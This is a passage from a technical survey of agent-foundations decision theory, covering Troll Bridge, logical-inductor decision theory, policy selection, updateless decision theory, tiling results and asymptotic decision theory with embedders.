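Appel then adds a wealthy trader called the enforcer, which buys contracts that pay a dollar if the agent crosses successfully and lapse if it stays. Once the value of staying has settled within 0.005 of 0.5, the enforcer starts buying when the contracts' price falls below 51 cents, and it commits all its money by the time the price reaches 50.5 cents. As long as the other traders can't outspend it, the value of crossing stays above 0.505, so the agent always prefers to cross.

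To push the price down, the other traders must sell these contracts to the enforcer for 51 cents or less. With exploration at 1 percent, they lose an average of about 48 cents per contract to the enforcer, because nearly every crossing succeeds.

The proof of disaster now fails at its third step, which requires that the agent would believe B_n and stay if a proof of B_n appeared. The enforcer could outspend the traders who relied on that proof, and the agent would then cross safely. PA therefore can't derive "if B_n is provable, then B_n" this way. The agent never has to ignore a proof that the bridge will blow up, because the proof doesn't appear.

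Appel's argument is incomplete because it assumes without proof that traders who lose money on average will almost certainly never become rich enough to outspend a sufficiently wealthy enforcer. Appel is confident of this because similar results hold for gamblers who keep making losing bets. The argument also requires reports of safe crossings and explosions to arrive without bias. If reports of explosions came promptly and reports of safe crossings came very late, the enforcer could run out of money.

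The modified market also isn't strictly a logical inductor. When a proof appears, the market's limited traders may correct the price so slowly that an outside trader can make unlimited profits by placing rapidly growing bets on proved sentences. Appel says that the theorems in Garrabrant and colleagues' paper still hold, because the traders in their proofs don't need to make such large bets or can be redesigned to avoid them. Still, Appel calls the solution "horribly hacky" because it relies on an enforcer designed for this one problem.

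Demski objects in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021) that the looser link has no principled justification. Traders can profit when market prices lag behind proofs, which is a reason to tighten the link, and the theory of good beliefs gives no reason to leave it loose. But an agent that improved its beliefs by tightening the link would stop crossing.

### Is the troll unfair?

In *Musings on Exploration*, Appel argues that we shouldn't expect an agent to succeed on Troll Bridge, because a similar troll could defeat almost any learner. For example, some learning algorithms add a bonus to the value of an action that might teach them something. A troll could blow up the bridge whenever that bonus is above a certain level. If the learner started with a low estimate of the value of crossing, it would cross only because of the bonus, and every attempt would fail. A person might fail too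 if the troll blew up the bridge whenever they felt like trying something unusual.

Appel compares this with a randomised trial, which helps show what an action causes. A troll that punishes experiments removes the main way to learn about causes, so we learn little about the learner from its failure. Appel's one possible exception is Thompson sampling, in which the learner picks a hypothesis at random according to its probability and takes the action that is best if that hypothesis is true. It has no separate exploration step to punish. But when a commenter pointed out that it still randomises, Appel agreed that a troll could defeat a variant of it by blowing up the bridge whenever crossing was not the learner's top-ranked action.

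Demski agrees that a troll can defeat ordinary learners this way, but he thinks Troll Bridge raises a different problem. A learner that doesn't reason logically will cross, get +10 and keep crossing if it starts with a high estimate of the value of crossing, so its failure depends on its starting beliefs. The logical agent refuses to cross regardless of what it believed at the start.

A troll could also make every learner fail by blowing up the bridge unless the learner already had a record of safe crossings. No learner could acquire such a record, so its refusal to cross would not reveal a mistake. In Eisenstat's problem, by contrast, the agent could cross safely.

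Appel's argument is persuasive when the troll punishes exploration, and it implies that an exploring agent may fail wherever someone can detect its experiments. It doesn't explain why the agent with no exploration step beyond the chicken rule fails. That agent never acts under the rule, so the troll never interferes with its learning, yet the agent is still certain that the bridge would blow up if it crossed.

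### Does the agent think it controls arithmetic?

Demski's main complaint about the proof-based agent is that it behaves as if crossing could make PA inconsistent. No action can change whether PA is consistent, so this looks like a mistake about the effects of crossing.

Eisenstat traces the mistake to the step from "the agent takes this action" to "its search for a proof succeeded". This step is valid, but it reasons from an effect to its cause. In a causal model, we would cut the links between the action and its causes and then follow only the action's effects. Eisenstat notes that we have no good equivalent for logical facts.

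Demski compares the problem with the smoking lesion, a standard objection to evidential decision theory. There, smoking is harmless, but a lesion causes both cancer and a desire to smoke. An evidential agent may refuse to smoke because smoking would be evidence of the lesion. In Troll Bridge, an inconsistency corresponds to the lesion, since it would cause both the crossing and the explosion.

Some commenters defend the agent, arguing that its inference is correct for its own source code. An agent with this program crosses only if something has gone wrong, so anyone who saw it step onto the bridge should expect an explosion. One commenter adds that an agent built to act only when certain of its own consistency would never act, but that its reasoning wouldn't be mistaken. Another thinks the inference is right for an observer but wrong for the agent while it is deciding, and Demski agrees.

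His example is a chess player who sees that sacrificing the queen would force checkmate in four moves. The player reasons that only bad players risk their queen and that a bad player would bungle the checkmate, so the player decides against the sacrifice. In the discussion, Demski conceded that a move that looks bad can be real evidence that the player will make more mistakes. He rejects the circular case, where the expected mistakes are the only reason for thinking the move is bad.

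He also accepts that an agent acting on proofs may be reasoning sensibly, since it would never cross without a guarantee. He does not extend this to the agent that uses probabilities, which could cross as a calculated risk but is certain, because of circular reasoning, that crossing would end in disaster. Anyone defending that agent too would have to accept a payoff of 0 where crossing would bring 10, and give up the idea that an agent's estimate for an action should describe what the action would cause.

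### Counterfactual beliefs that a proof does not fix

In 2021, Demski proposed that the agent choose actions using a separate estimate of what each would lead to, called a counterfactual expectation. Proving "if the agent crosses, its utility is −10" would lower the expected utility conditional on crossing to −10, but the counterfactual expectation could remain at +10.

This blocks the proof at step 3. If PA proved B, the agent could still cross because its counterfactual expectation was high. The troll would have no reason to act, the agent would get +10, and B would be false. PA can no longer show that B would be true if it were provable, so Löb's theorem doesn't apply. With no proof of B, the conditional expectation can also stay at +10. The two expectations agree, and would differ only if PA proved B.

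Demski wants an agent's counterfactual and conditional expectations to agree in reality because he has a Dutch book argument against any agent for which they differ. It is difficult to make the two estimates converge through experience without letting a proof force them to agree.

One of Demski's suggestions is a new kind of conditional contract. Traders in a logical inductor build such contracts from ordinary shares, so a proof of B immediately makes shares in "the agent crosses and the bridge survives" worthless and lowers the value of crossing. Demski would instead let them trade the contract as a single item, which pays out only if the agent crosses and refunds the buyer if it stays. A trader who relied on the proof would then make money only if the agent crossed and the bridge blew up. If every ordinary crossing had been safe, the contract's price could stay high.

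This would mean giving up the definition of a conditional price as a ratio of two ordinary prices. The agent could value an action highly despite a proof that the action leads to a bad outcome, so it would need another protection against wishful estimates. Demski hopes experience would provide that protection, but he has not constructed a market that works this way.

A new troll could blow up the bridge whenever the agent's counterfactual and conditional expectations differed. Demski replies that such a troll would punish any agent that didn't choose by conditional expectations, while agents that do choose by them refuse to cross. No agent could cross safely, so refusing would not be a mistake.

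A troll that targets the agent's counterfactual reasoning is harder to dismiss. Suppose the agent derived its counterfactuals in a formal system that could prove as much about itself as PA can. The troll could then blow up the bridge if that system were inconsistent, and the original proof would work inside the system. To avoid this, the rules for counterfactuals would have to be too weak to support the proof but strong enough for the agent to learn from experience what its actions do.

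## Deciding when the agent is being predicted

Agents more often deal with others who care only about what the agent will do, and who act on a forecast of it, than with a troll that punishes the agent's way of reasoning. The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. The agent can take an opaque box alone or take both it and a transparent box that holds $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty.

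Causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes, because the choice can't change what the opaque box holds and the other box adds $1,000. Evidential decision theory recommends taking only the opaque box, because an agent that learned it had done so would expect to find the million inside. LIDT makes the same comparison as evidential decision theory, but with forced exploration it can learn to take both boxes.

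Garrabrant shows this by adding a predictor to the 5-and-10 problem. The predictor is the agent's own inductor, and the utility on day n is

U_n = (A_n + 100 × P_n(A_n = 5)) / 1000.

Taking 10 instead of 5 adds 0.005, but being expected to take 5 adds up to 0.1. If the agent always took 5, the price of "A_n = 5" would tend to 1 and the agent would earn 0.105 a day. If it always took 10, the price would tend to 0 and the agent would earn 0.010 a day.

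Suppose the agent follows the exploration rule with ε = 0.01. Its payoffs then depend on which action it usually takes:

| Usual action | Price of "A_n = 5" | Utility if it takes 5 today | Utility if it takes 10 today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.104 | 0.109 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.006 | 0.011 |

In both rows, taking 10 pays 0.005 more. The market sets the price before the agent acts, with no information about whether the agent is about to explore, so exploring doesn't change the price. Traders can use the price like any other computed number. They learn that the reward for being predicted is the same whichever action the agent takes, so the two conditional expectations differ only by 0.005 in favour of 10. The agent switches to 10, and its income falls from about 0.104 a day to about 0.011.

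The price of "A_n = 5" varies slightly from day to day, because an agent that usually takes 10 explores when the price falls below ε. The price is slightly lower on the days when the agent takes 5, but the market keeps it so close to ε that the difference vanishes.

This failure can occur without a wealthy trader or a false estimate. Garrabrant traces it to exploration, which gives the agent two possible reasons for taking any action. It can take 5 because 5 looks best or because the exploration rule requires it, and a predictor may foresee only the first case. The agent learns what happens when it takes 5 unpredictably, and wrongly assumes the same would happen if it took 5 every day.

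A much stronger predictor would remove the difficulty. If it could predict the explorations, exploring by taking 5 would earn 0.105 and exploring by taking 10 would earn 0.010, so the agent would learn to take 5.

### Imitators and weaker predictors

The same reasoning leads the agent to defect in a prisoner's dilemma against an opponent that tries to imitate it. Suppose two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0.8 and the other gets nothing. The opponent has about as much computing power as the agent and cooperates when it expects the agent to cooperate.

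If the two start out cooperating, the opponent can't foresee the days on which the agent explores by defecting. The agent gets 0.8 on those days instead of 0.6, and learns to defect. The opponent then expects defection and defects too, so each gets 0.2, and the agent gets nothing if it explores by cooperating. The agent doesn't connect the drop from 0.6 to 0.2 with its own behaviour, because on any given day the opponent's move is independent of whether the agent explores.

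In Agent Simulates Predictor (ASP), the agent has more computing power than the predictor. Demski's version in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* is a Newcomb problem in which the agent uses the market of day n and the predictor uses that of an earlier day, g(n). The predictor fills the opaque box if its price for "the agent takes one box" is at least 95 percent.

The agent can rerun the predictor's computation, so it knows what is in the opaque box before it chooses. Whatever the box holds, taking both is worth $1,000 more, so LIDT takes both except when it explores. The predictor has less computing power but can still learn this pattern, so it leaves the box empty and the agent ends up with $1,000 a day. If the predictor had been strong enough to foresee the agent's explorations, the agent would have learned to take one box and earned $1,000,000 a day, so its extra computing power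 costs it $999,000 a day.

### Policies that a learner can settle on

Other kinds of learner fail in the same way. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies learners that estimate the reward from each action and increasingly take the action with the highest estimate. Its motivating example is a self-driving car that decides at random each day whether to drive carefully or aggressively. Other drivers don't know which it has chosen, so careful driving looks better. Once many such cars always drive carefully, other drivers learn to cut in front of them, and careful driving gives less reward than the random trials suggested.

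A policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. Bell and colleagues call a policy ratifiable if, given that the learner follows it, no other action has a higher expected reward than the ones the learner takes. They prove that a learner of this kind can converge only to a ratifiable policy, provided its estimates become accurate and it eventually almost always takes the action with the highest estimate. If the learner settled on a policy under which some other action had a higher expected reward, its accurate estimates would lead it to change its behaviour.

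In their version of Newcomb's problem, a learner that takes one box with probability p expects 10p from taking one box and 10p + 5 from taking both. Taking both pays more for every p, so the only ratifiable policy is always to take both, which earns 5. But the average reward of the policy as a whole is

p × 10p + (1 − p) × (10p + 5) = 5 + 5p,

which is highest at p = 1. So the best policy is one to which the learner cannot converge.

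The theorem doesn't cover Garrabrant's agent, because with a fixed ε it never completely stops taking the action that looks worse. But in his game, too, taking 10 yields 0.005 more than taking 5 under every policy, so only "always take 10" is ratifiable.

A ratifiable policy can be the best one. In the Death in Damascus problem, the agent chooses between two cities and dies if it goes to the one where Death expects to find it. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each city with equal probability, and this is also the best policy. But a learner that always gives nearly all its probability to one action can't converge to an even mixture, so it never settles on any policy. A learner that stops exploring might by luck keep taking one box in Newcomb's problem, because its estimate for taking both boxes may never become accurate. It might equally keep taking 5 in the original 5-and-10 problem.

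### Letting an early market choose the policy

One response is to make exploration predictable to others, so that the agent learns what happens when it reliably takes an action. But if the agent's own market can also predict the exploration, its conditional prices become unreliable again. *Predictable Exploration* also points out that in the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that predictably cooperates gives its opponent a reason to defect, so the agent learns to defect too.

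The agent could instead explore using coins made from an early day's prices. That day's market can't predict these coins, but anyone who runs the inductor for longer can compute them. If the agent also chooses its action from the early prices, its estimates are good, but it ignores everything it has learned since. If it chooses from later prices, those prices already reflect whether it will explore, and the agent again divides by a price close to zero.

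Policy selection, which Demski described in December 2017, uses the early prices to choose a policy and the later prices to carry it out. On day n, the agent does the following:

1. It runs the inductor up to day f(n), which is much earlier than day n. For example, f(n) could be the logarithm of n.
2. It considers a limited set of policies, which here are programs that take the day-n prices as input and output an action. For each policy, it uses the early prices to compute the expected utility of adopting it.
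3. It adopts the policy with the highest expected utility, except that it sometimes explores by adopting a policy at random.
4. It runs the inductor up to day n and takes the action that the policy gives for those prices.

LIDT without exploration is one of the available policies, since a program can compare the day-n conditional expectations and choose the action with the higher one. An agent that faces no predictor can therefore still use everything it has learned by day n.

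The set of policies has to grow over time so that it eventually includes the best one. If it grows too quickly, it will contain many poorly estimated policies, and the one that looks best is likely to be one the market has overvalued. If it grows slowly enough, a trader can find the policies near the top and correct their prices by betting that they are overvalued.

In Garrabrant's game, if f grows slowly enough, traders on day n can work out which policy the early stage adopted. The day-n price then reflects the policy, so exploring "always take 5" earns about 0.105 and exploring "always take 10" earns about 0.010. The agent learns to adopt "always take 5". In ASP, f(n) has to be small enough compared with g(n) for the predictor to work out which policy the agent adopted. The best policy then takes one box with a probability just above the predictor's 95 percent threshold. At 96 percent,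 for example, the agent always gets the million and gets the extra $1,000 on one day in 25, for an average of $1,000,040.

Policy selection also resists XOR blackmail. Suppose a house has a 1 percent chance of having termites, which would cost the owner $10,000. A reliable predictor sends the owner a letter demanding $100 if exactly one of two things is true: the house has termites, or the owner will pay on receiving the letter. An evidential agent that gets the letter pays, because if it pays, the letter implies that there are no termites. But an owner who would pay loses $199 on average, $100 from termites and $99 from the 99 percent chance of getting the letter, while an owner who would refuse loses only the $100 from termites. The early stage of policy selection chooses to refuse, because it chooses before any letter arrives and neither policy changes the chance of termites.

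In the prisoner's dilemma, Demski suggests that the agent might adopt a policy called NicerBot, which cooperates with a slightly higher probability than it estimates the other player will. This gives the other player a reason to cooperate, and two NicerBots push each other towards full cooperation. But the policy isn't stable, because a player facing NicerBot does better by cooperating slightly less often than NicerBot. *Predictable Exploration* adds that LIDT would defect against NicerBot, and that a clever opponent could defect selectively to teach the agent a more generous policy.

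A comment beneath the same post explains why choosing early suits an inductor better than a proof-based agent. Suppose the predictor uses a stronger theory than the agent's and fills the box if it finds a proof that the agent takes one box. To choose one box early, a proof-based agent has to act while it can still show that the predictor will find such a proof, but after it has thought long enough to show that the predictor's proofs are trustworthy. A version of Löb's theorem for limited proof searches makes it unlikely that the agent can do both at once. An inductor can learn to trust a stronger theory's results without proving them correct, so there is probably a stage at which it can choose well.

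### Too early or too late

Policy selection depends on the function f, and Demski offers no principle for choosing it. If f picks too early a stage, the prices at that stage may still be nonsense. For example, if f(n) is the base-2 logarithm of n, the agent's policy on day 1,000,000 comes from the market of day 20, and the agent would not use the market of day 1,000 until about day 10^301.

If the early stage comes too late, it has already settled questions that the agent should have treated as open. In ASP, an early stage that can work out the prediction will adopt a policy of taking both boxes. In another of Demski's examples, a designer runs an agent only after checking that it will plant flowers. The agent would rather not plant them, but it prefers planting them to never existing. If the early stage doesn't yet know whether the agent exists, it adopts a policy of planting flowers so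 that the designer will run the agent. If it can already infer that the agent exists, it sees only the disadvantage of planting.

No single f suits every problem. A slower-growing f lets the agent handle weaker predictors, but the agent then takes longer to reach sensible policies. Stuart Armstrong asked whether the agent could look for problems in which it is being predicted at the start, and settle its response as soon as it found one. Demski replied that the first market states are not good enough for the agent to recognise these problems.

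Richard Ngo suggested adding another stage, in which a still earlier market determines how the early market is used to choose. Martín Soto replied that extra stages better protect the agent from learning things too soon but make it rely on even less informed prices. If the logarithm of the day were taken twice, the policy on day 1,000,000 would depend on the market of day 4. Soto considers the problem unsolvable in general, because an agent would have to know in advance which information it ought to use. Working that out would require thinking, during which the agent might learn the very facts it needed to ignore when choosing.

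### A bit that the agent already knows

In ASP, the agent's choice can influence the prediction that determines its payoff, but in counterfactual mugging, which Nesov proposed in 2009, it can't. A predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads it asks the agent for $10, and on tails it gives the agent $100 if the agent would have paid on heads. A policy of paying earns $45 on average, but once the agent has seen heads, paying can only lose it $10. The logical version replaces the coin with a hard-to-compute mathematical fact, such as whether a remote digit of π is odd.

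Garrabrant's version uses a random bit b, which the agent knows on day n and the predictor doesn't. The predictor has its own inductor Q, which is otherwise much more powerful than the agent's and gives each value of b a probability of one half. It can also work out accurately what the agent would do if someone told it a false value of b. The agent's utility is

U_n = (A_n + 100 × b × Q_n(A_n = 5 | b = 0)) / 1000.

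If b is 1, the agent gets a reward of up to 0.1 for what it would have done if b had been 0. If b is 0, it gets no such reward. The possible policies earn:

| Policy | If b = 0 | If b = 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take 10 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Always take 5 | 0.005 | 0.105 | 0.055 |
| Take 5 if b = 0 and 10 if b = 1 | 0.005 | 0.110 | 0.0575 |

LIDT learns to take 10 in both cases. When b is 0, the agent loses 0.005 by taking 5 and gains nothing. When b is 1, the agent's action can't change what it would have done if b had been 0. Exploration doesn't help, even though this predictor can foresee it, because the loss and the reward never occur on the same day.

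Garrabrant argues that the problem looks contrived but arises whenever someone has a secret. People with nothing to hide sometimes refuse to answer questions, even though this somewhat hurts their social standing, so that refusing won't give them away when they do have a secret. *UDT1.01*, a series that Appel began in 2024, gives Garrabrant as an example. In games where some players are secretly werewolves, he never answers questions about whose side he is on, even when he is an innocent villager.

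An agent that didn't yet know b would want to commit to the best policy, so it would want to replace LIDT with a different decision rule. Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai introduced in 2009, makes this commitment unnecessary by evaluating choices using the agent's prior, meaning its probabilities before it made any observations. The first version, UDT 1.0, receives an observation and chooses the response with the highest expected utility according to the prior. The revised version, UDT 1.1, chooses a policy for all possible observations at once.

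*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) illustrates the difference with an agent that chooses a red or green button twice, with its memory of the first choice erased in between. The agent gets $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing for a mixture. It knows whether it is making the first or the second choice, so UDT 1.0 chooses a response to each separately. If, under its prior, it will probably choose red at the other time, it chooses red now. UDT 1.1 compares complete policies and chooses green both times.

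Policy selection should also earn 0.0575 in Garrabrant's problem, because the agent chooses its policy at the early stage, before it receives the bit. If a mathematical fact replaces the bit, whether the agent already knows the fact at that stage depends on how much computing it has done. The agent needs a state in which it doesn't know the fact but is sensible about everything else.

### No state of ignorance to return to

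An ordinary Bayesian agent gets its current probabilities by conditioning a prior on what it has observed, so it can set one observation aside and reason from the rest. But a logical inductor's prices change because its traders have done more computing and gained or lost money, and its first prices can be almost anything.

*Universal Inductors* defines an object that looks more like a prior. A universal inductor gives probabilities to infinite strings of 0s and 1s, and its prices form a logical inductor that receives no theorems. The agent supplies facts by conditioning on them. Leaving out some of these facts might recover the agent's earlier ignorance.

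*Doubts about Updatelessness* shows why this fails for a digit of π. Let c be the probability that the universal inductor gives, in the limit, to the complete binary expansion of π. This is above zero because a short program prints the expansion. Let p_n be the probability of the first n digits alone. Strings that match π for n digits and differ from it later have a total probability of p_n − c, which tends to zero because each of them eventually reaches a wrong digit. Given the first n digits, the probability that all the rest also belong to π is

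c / p_n,

which tends to 1. If c were 0.001 and p_n were 0.00101, the inductor would be about 99 percent sure of every later digit, including those too remote for anyone to compute. A universal inductor can be uncertain about which theory or string describes its world, but that is different from being uncertain about the output of a known computation.

The post applies this to a mugging that depends on a remote digit. If the digit is 1, the agent receives $2 provided it would have paid on a 0. If the digit is 0, the agent loses $1 if it pays. An agent that thought both values equally likely would adopt a policy of paying, for an average gain of 50 cents. A universal inductor that has seen enough digits adopts that policy only when the remote digit is 1. This looks ideal, because the agent gets the $2 when the digit is 1 and never has to pay the $1.

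But the agent gets the $2 only if the predictor concludes that it would have paid had the digit been 0, and this question may have no definite answer. The inductor's traders calculate π by countless methods, some disguised or encrypted, so changing the digit consistently would mean changing much of mathematics. If the predictor changes only the calculations it can recognise, an inductor whose traders use disguised methods still believes that the digit is 1 and keeps its policy of paying, so the agent gets the reward. An inductor whose traders use ordinary methods comes to believe that the digit is 0 and does not pay, so the agent gets nothing. The payoff then depends on how the agent happens to calculate π, and the post describes such a problem as unfair.

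A second obstacle is that the results of an agent's own thinking act as observations. An agent could run an inductor for a while, use its prices to choose a policy, and then follow that policy whatever it observes in the world. The policy would not cover the prices used to choose it. The agent could plan for those prices too, but comparing such plans would take more computation, whose results would again be unplanned. *UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea*, also by Appel, adds that versions of an agent with different unplanned observations may disagree about what the agent's actions affect, and so work against each other.

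Demski and colleagues consider making a policy depend on the agent's whole list of beliefs. But an inductor prices only finitely many sentences on any day, and a sentence stating all those prices would be much longer than any sentence it prices that day, so the market has no price for it.

Even without mathematical uncertainty, a complete policy is hard to find. Appel considers an agent that makes one of two possible observations at each step and then takes one of two actions. Over ten steps, it needs a response to each of 1,023 possible histories, so there are 2^1023 policies, or about 10^308. For every policy, some environment rewards it and punishes all the others, so no agent can learn to do well in every environment, and progress requires a narrower class of them. Appel concludes that UDT hides the difficulty of finding a policy by assuming that the agent's prior already contains an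 enormous amount of information.

### Which earlier self should decide

Appel, writing as Diffractor (2024), planned a series of ten posts, with an algorithm in the eighth. It lists five so far. The series doesn't yet combine the algorithm with a logical inductor, but it clarifies when an agent should let an earlier version of itself decide.

An agent usually does better by waiting, because it may learn something that changes the best choice, as the parity of the digit did in the earlier gamble on π. Appel reports that logical inductors come to prefer waiting for this reason, under certain assumptions. The least secure assumption is that committing to an action now is worth no more than the value the agent expects its later self to assign to that action. This is false in ASP. A weak predictor may respond to a commitment it can see now but be unable to follow the later self's reasoning. Committing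 to one box now is then worth a million dollars, which the later self will leave out of its estimates.

Under Appel's rule, the beliefs the agent uses depend on the kind of effect. For the ordinary consequences of an action, it uses its present beliefs. For effects on an earlier prediction, it uses the beliefs of the past self that expected the present choice to affect that prediction. For effects on how things would have gone if a fact had turned out differently, it uses the beliefs of its latest self that didn't know the fact. Still earlier selves have no reason to make the decision, because they would expect to decide better after learning more.

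The agent can still break a commitment, despite these earlier beliefs, if the present consequences of keeping it turn out to be far worse than the earlier self expected. Policy selection is more rigid, since the early market chooses the whole policy in advance.

Soto argues in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024) that no rule of this kind can be right for every agent. Letting an action depend on a piece of information helps the agent adapt, but may let others exploit the agent. The agent has to decide in advance which is more likely, so its decision depends on its prior. Agents with different priors may make incompatible commitments. In the game of chicken, for example, a player who commits first to driving straight wins if the other then swerves, but if both players commit before thinking about each other, they will crash.

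Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that an updateless agent never has to avoid information, because it can learn a fact and still respond as its earlier self would have wanted. Soto agreed, but replied that the earlier self must choose that response before it knows which other agents it will face. Yudkowsky's point shows that learning need not harm an updateless agent, but it doesn't show that agents with different priors will coordinate.

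Another commenter proposed that agents ignore their observations when choosing a policy but make full use of their computations. Such an agent would always have a reason to think clearly, and it could still cooperate in many Newcomb-like problems. The commenter accepted that it would lose in muggings about mathematical facts. It would also fail in ASP, where the agent can compute the prediction itself. Soto objected that the line between observation and computation isn't sharp, and that an agent that follows the proposal may still face others that don't.

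### When an agent would keep its decision rule

One argument for updatelessness is that an agent without it would want to change its own decision rule. Demski and colleagues examine when an expected-utility agent would not want to do this. They say a property of an agent "tiles" if earlier versions of the agent would not choose to remove it from later ones.

To show that UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers to modify itself, Demski and colleagues need to assume only that the environment is fair. This means that an agent's expected utility depends on what it does and not on whether it modifies itself to do it. Any policy that includes a self-modification then has the same value as an ordinary policy with the same outward behaviour, which UDT 1.1 has already considered. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because a real agent can't choose its whole policy in a single calculation.

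Their main theorem is about UDT 1.0, which chooses each response separately and need not know what it will choose in other situations. Suppose that in situation X it can force itself to take action c in situation Y. The argument goes as follows:

1. By a fairness assumption, the modification is worth as much as an ordinary action in X that looks the same from outside, given that the agent will take c in Y anyway.
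2. This is worth no more than the best available pair of actions for X and Y.
3. The agent expects its own rule to choose an action in Y that belongs to such a pair, and expects to do at least as well by relying on the rule as it would if it knew the action.
4. So some ordinary action in X is worth at least as much as the modification.

Step 3 contains the strongest assumptions. The agent must know, or overestimate, how good its later action will be, though it doesn't have to know what that action is. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you find it. They also assume that the agent's responses never conflict, although they did with the red and green buttons, and that a modification changes only one response.

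The theorem doesn't apply to an agent that uses a logical inductor, because the inductor has no suitable prior and the proof needs an agent that can reason perfectly about its own expectations. A follow-up draft, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, weakens the assumption about later actions by allowing a gap in the agent's estimate, as long as learning reduces the average gap to zero.

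Demski and colleagues also describe how an updateless agent should treat a bad prior. In a variant of counterfactual mugging, the predictor uses a biased coin, and every bias is equally likely. The agent sees some practice tosses before the toss that counts. If the predictor asks what the agent would have done after seeing the same practice tosses, the agent should use them to estimate the bias and agree to pay if the estimated probability of heads is below 10/11. At 10/11, the expected gain of 100 × 1/11 equals the expected loss of 10 × 10/11. If the predictor instead averages over all the practice tosses the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore them and pay.

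So an updateless agent can use any evidence that the predictor holds fixed. *Doubts about Updatelessness* gives a similar example, a mugging that pays $2 if a decisive bit is 1 and costs $1 if it is 0. A preliminary bit matches the decisive one 75 percent of the time. An agent that always agrees to pay earns 50 cents on average. If the predictor holds the preliminary bit fixed, an agent that looks at it and agrees to pay only when it is 1 earns 62.5 cents on average.

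To apply this to mathematical facts, the agent needs an account of what it observes when it thinks. In Eisenstat's unpublished Bayesian logical induction, each day's new price list is the observation. The construction leaves the prices of ordinary sentences almost unchanged and adds prices for the very long sentences that describe future price lists. The added prices are chosen so that the market's move from one day to the next is the same as conditioning on the new list. But the construction permits a market that assigns probability zero to any change in its prices. Demski and colleagues suggest further constraints to exclude such cases, and conjecture that some version of them would let UDT 1.0 work with an inductor.

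*An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions* instead asks whether a trusted account of what the agent would have earned under another strategy could replace the missing prior. The problem of known computations would then depend on the unsolved problem of valuing actions the agent doesn't take. In a later essay, *Coherent Care*, Demski considers the need for a prior a drawback of UDT, because someone has to decide which mathematical truths the prior should already contain.

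## Choosing among models of the environment

LIDT values an untaken action by dividing one price by another, and it has to explore to keep that ratio accurate. A designer can avoid the division by giving the agent explicit models of the environment. Each model is a program that takes any available action as input, including one the agent is certain not to take, and returns the payoff that would follow. The agent then only has to find out which model is right.

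Asymptotic decision theory (ADT) works this way. Researchers in agent foundations devised it in late 2016, some months after LIDT. In September 2018, Appel published a revised version that is easier to follow because it drops several restrictive assumptions.

### Embedders and the reality filter

In ADT, each model is called an embedder. For an embedder F, F_n(a) is the payoff, between 0 and 1, that the agent would get on day n in the modelled environment if it took action a. In the 5-and-10 problem, the correct embedder has F_n(5) = 0.5 and F_n(10) = 1. An embedder's payoffs may be random, as long as a program can approximate their probabilities.

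Computing F_n(a) may take far longer than a day. But it is a logically uncertain variable, so the market has an expectation for it. For each embedder F, we can therefore define an agent that optimises within F and ignores everything else:

opt_F = the action a with the highest E_n(F_n(a)).

Appel calls this the argmax agent. The value of the embedder is the payoff the market expects this agent to get if F is correct:

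V_n(F) = E_n(F_n(opt_F)).

ADT compares each embedder with experience before using it. Let ADT_n be the action the agent takes on day n and U_n the utility it actually receives. A correct embedder, given ADT_n as input, should return U_n. The reality filter measures how closely the market expects the two to agree:

R_n(F) = max(0, 1 − |E_n(F_n(ADT_n)) − E_n(U_n)| / δ_n).

The filter equals 1 when the two expectations are the same and falls to 0 when the gap between them reaches δ_n. The designer chooses these tolerances so that they shrink towards zero. On each day, the agent finds the embedder with the highest

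R_n(F) × V_n(F)

and takes the action opt_F. The choice is optimistic, because among the embedders that agree with experience, the agent acts on the one with the highest value.

Appel also requires the deductive process to list the value of U_n by the next day, or a narrow interval around it, since an exact payoff might have infinitely many digits. Appel shows that the gap for F tends to zero if each day's utility comes from running F on the agent's action with fresh random bits. If the gap kept exceeding some margin, a trader could sell whichever of the two quantities had the higher price and buy the other, in small amounts spread over many days. Random variation between days would average out, and the trader would keep the margin as profit.

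### Optimism in place of exploration

Suppose a machine has two buttons. The left button really pays 0.5 and the right one 0.8, and the designer gives the agent three embedders:

| Embedder | Payoff for left | Payoff for right |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Gloomy | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Rosy | 1 | 0.8 |

If LIDT held the beliefs in the gloomy row without exploring, it could press the left button forever. ADT starts with the rosy embedder, because it has the highest value, and presses left. The agent receives 0.5 where the rosy embedder predicts 1, so that embedder soon fails the filter. The other two embedders match the observed reward for pressing left. The accurate one has a value of 0.8 and the gloomy one only 0.5, so the agent switches to the right button.

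The rosy embedder then starts to pass again, because it is correct about the right button, and its value of 1 would lead the agent back to the left. Let q be the market's probability that the agent presses left. The rosy embedder's gap is 0.5q, so it ties with the accurate one when

1 − 0.5q/δ_n = 0.8, which gives q = 0.4 × δ_n.

With a tolerance of 0.01, the agent presses the left button about one day in 250, and less often as the tolerance shrinks. It presses left because that button is better according to one of its models, not because a rule forces it to. It can press it this rarely because that model has a poor record.

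ADT needs no exploration steps because an embedder's payoff for an untaken action is an ordinary number. A program can eventually compute F_n(10) whether or not the agent took 10. Unlike the wealthy trader's bets against taking 10, a bet on the value of F_n(10) never lapses, so a trader who underprices F_n(10) loses money.

The drawback is that the designer has to supply the embedders. Each one already specifies what would happen if the agent acted differently, and the filter tests its predictions only for the actions the agent actually takes.

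The list of embedders also has to be finite. Appel's example is a button that always gives an electric shock. Suppose a shock is worth 0 and leaving the button alone is worth 0.5. For every whole number k, the list contains an embedder in which the first k presses give shocks and every later press is worth 1. After 50 shocks, the embedder with k = 50 fits the history so far and has a value of 1, so the agent presses again. After the 51st shock, it moves on to the embedder with k = 51, and so on, so it gets a shock every day and never leaves the button alone. If the list stopped at k = 100, the agent would run out of untested embedders and would eventually leave the button alone on nearly all days.

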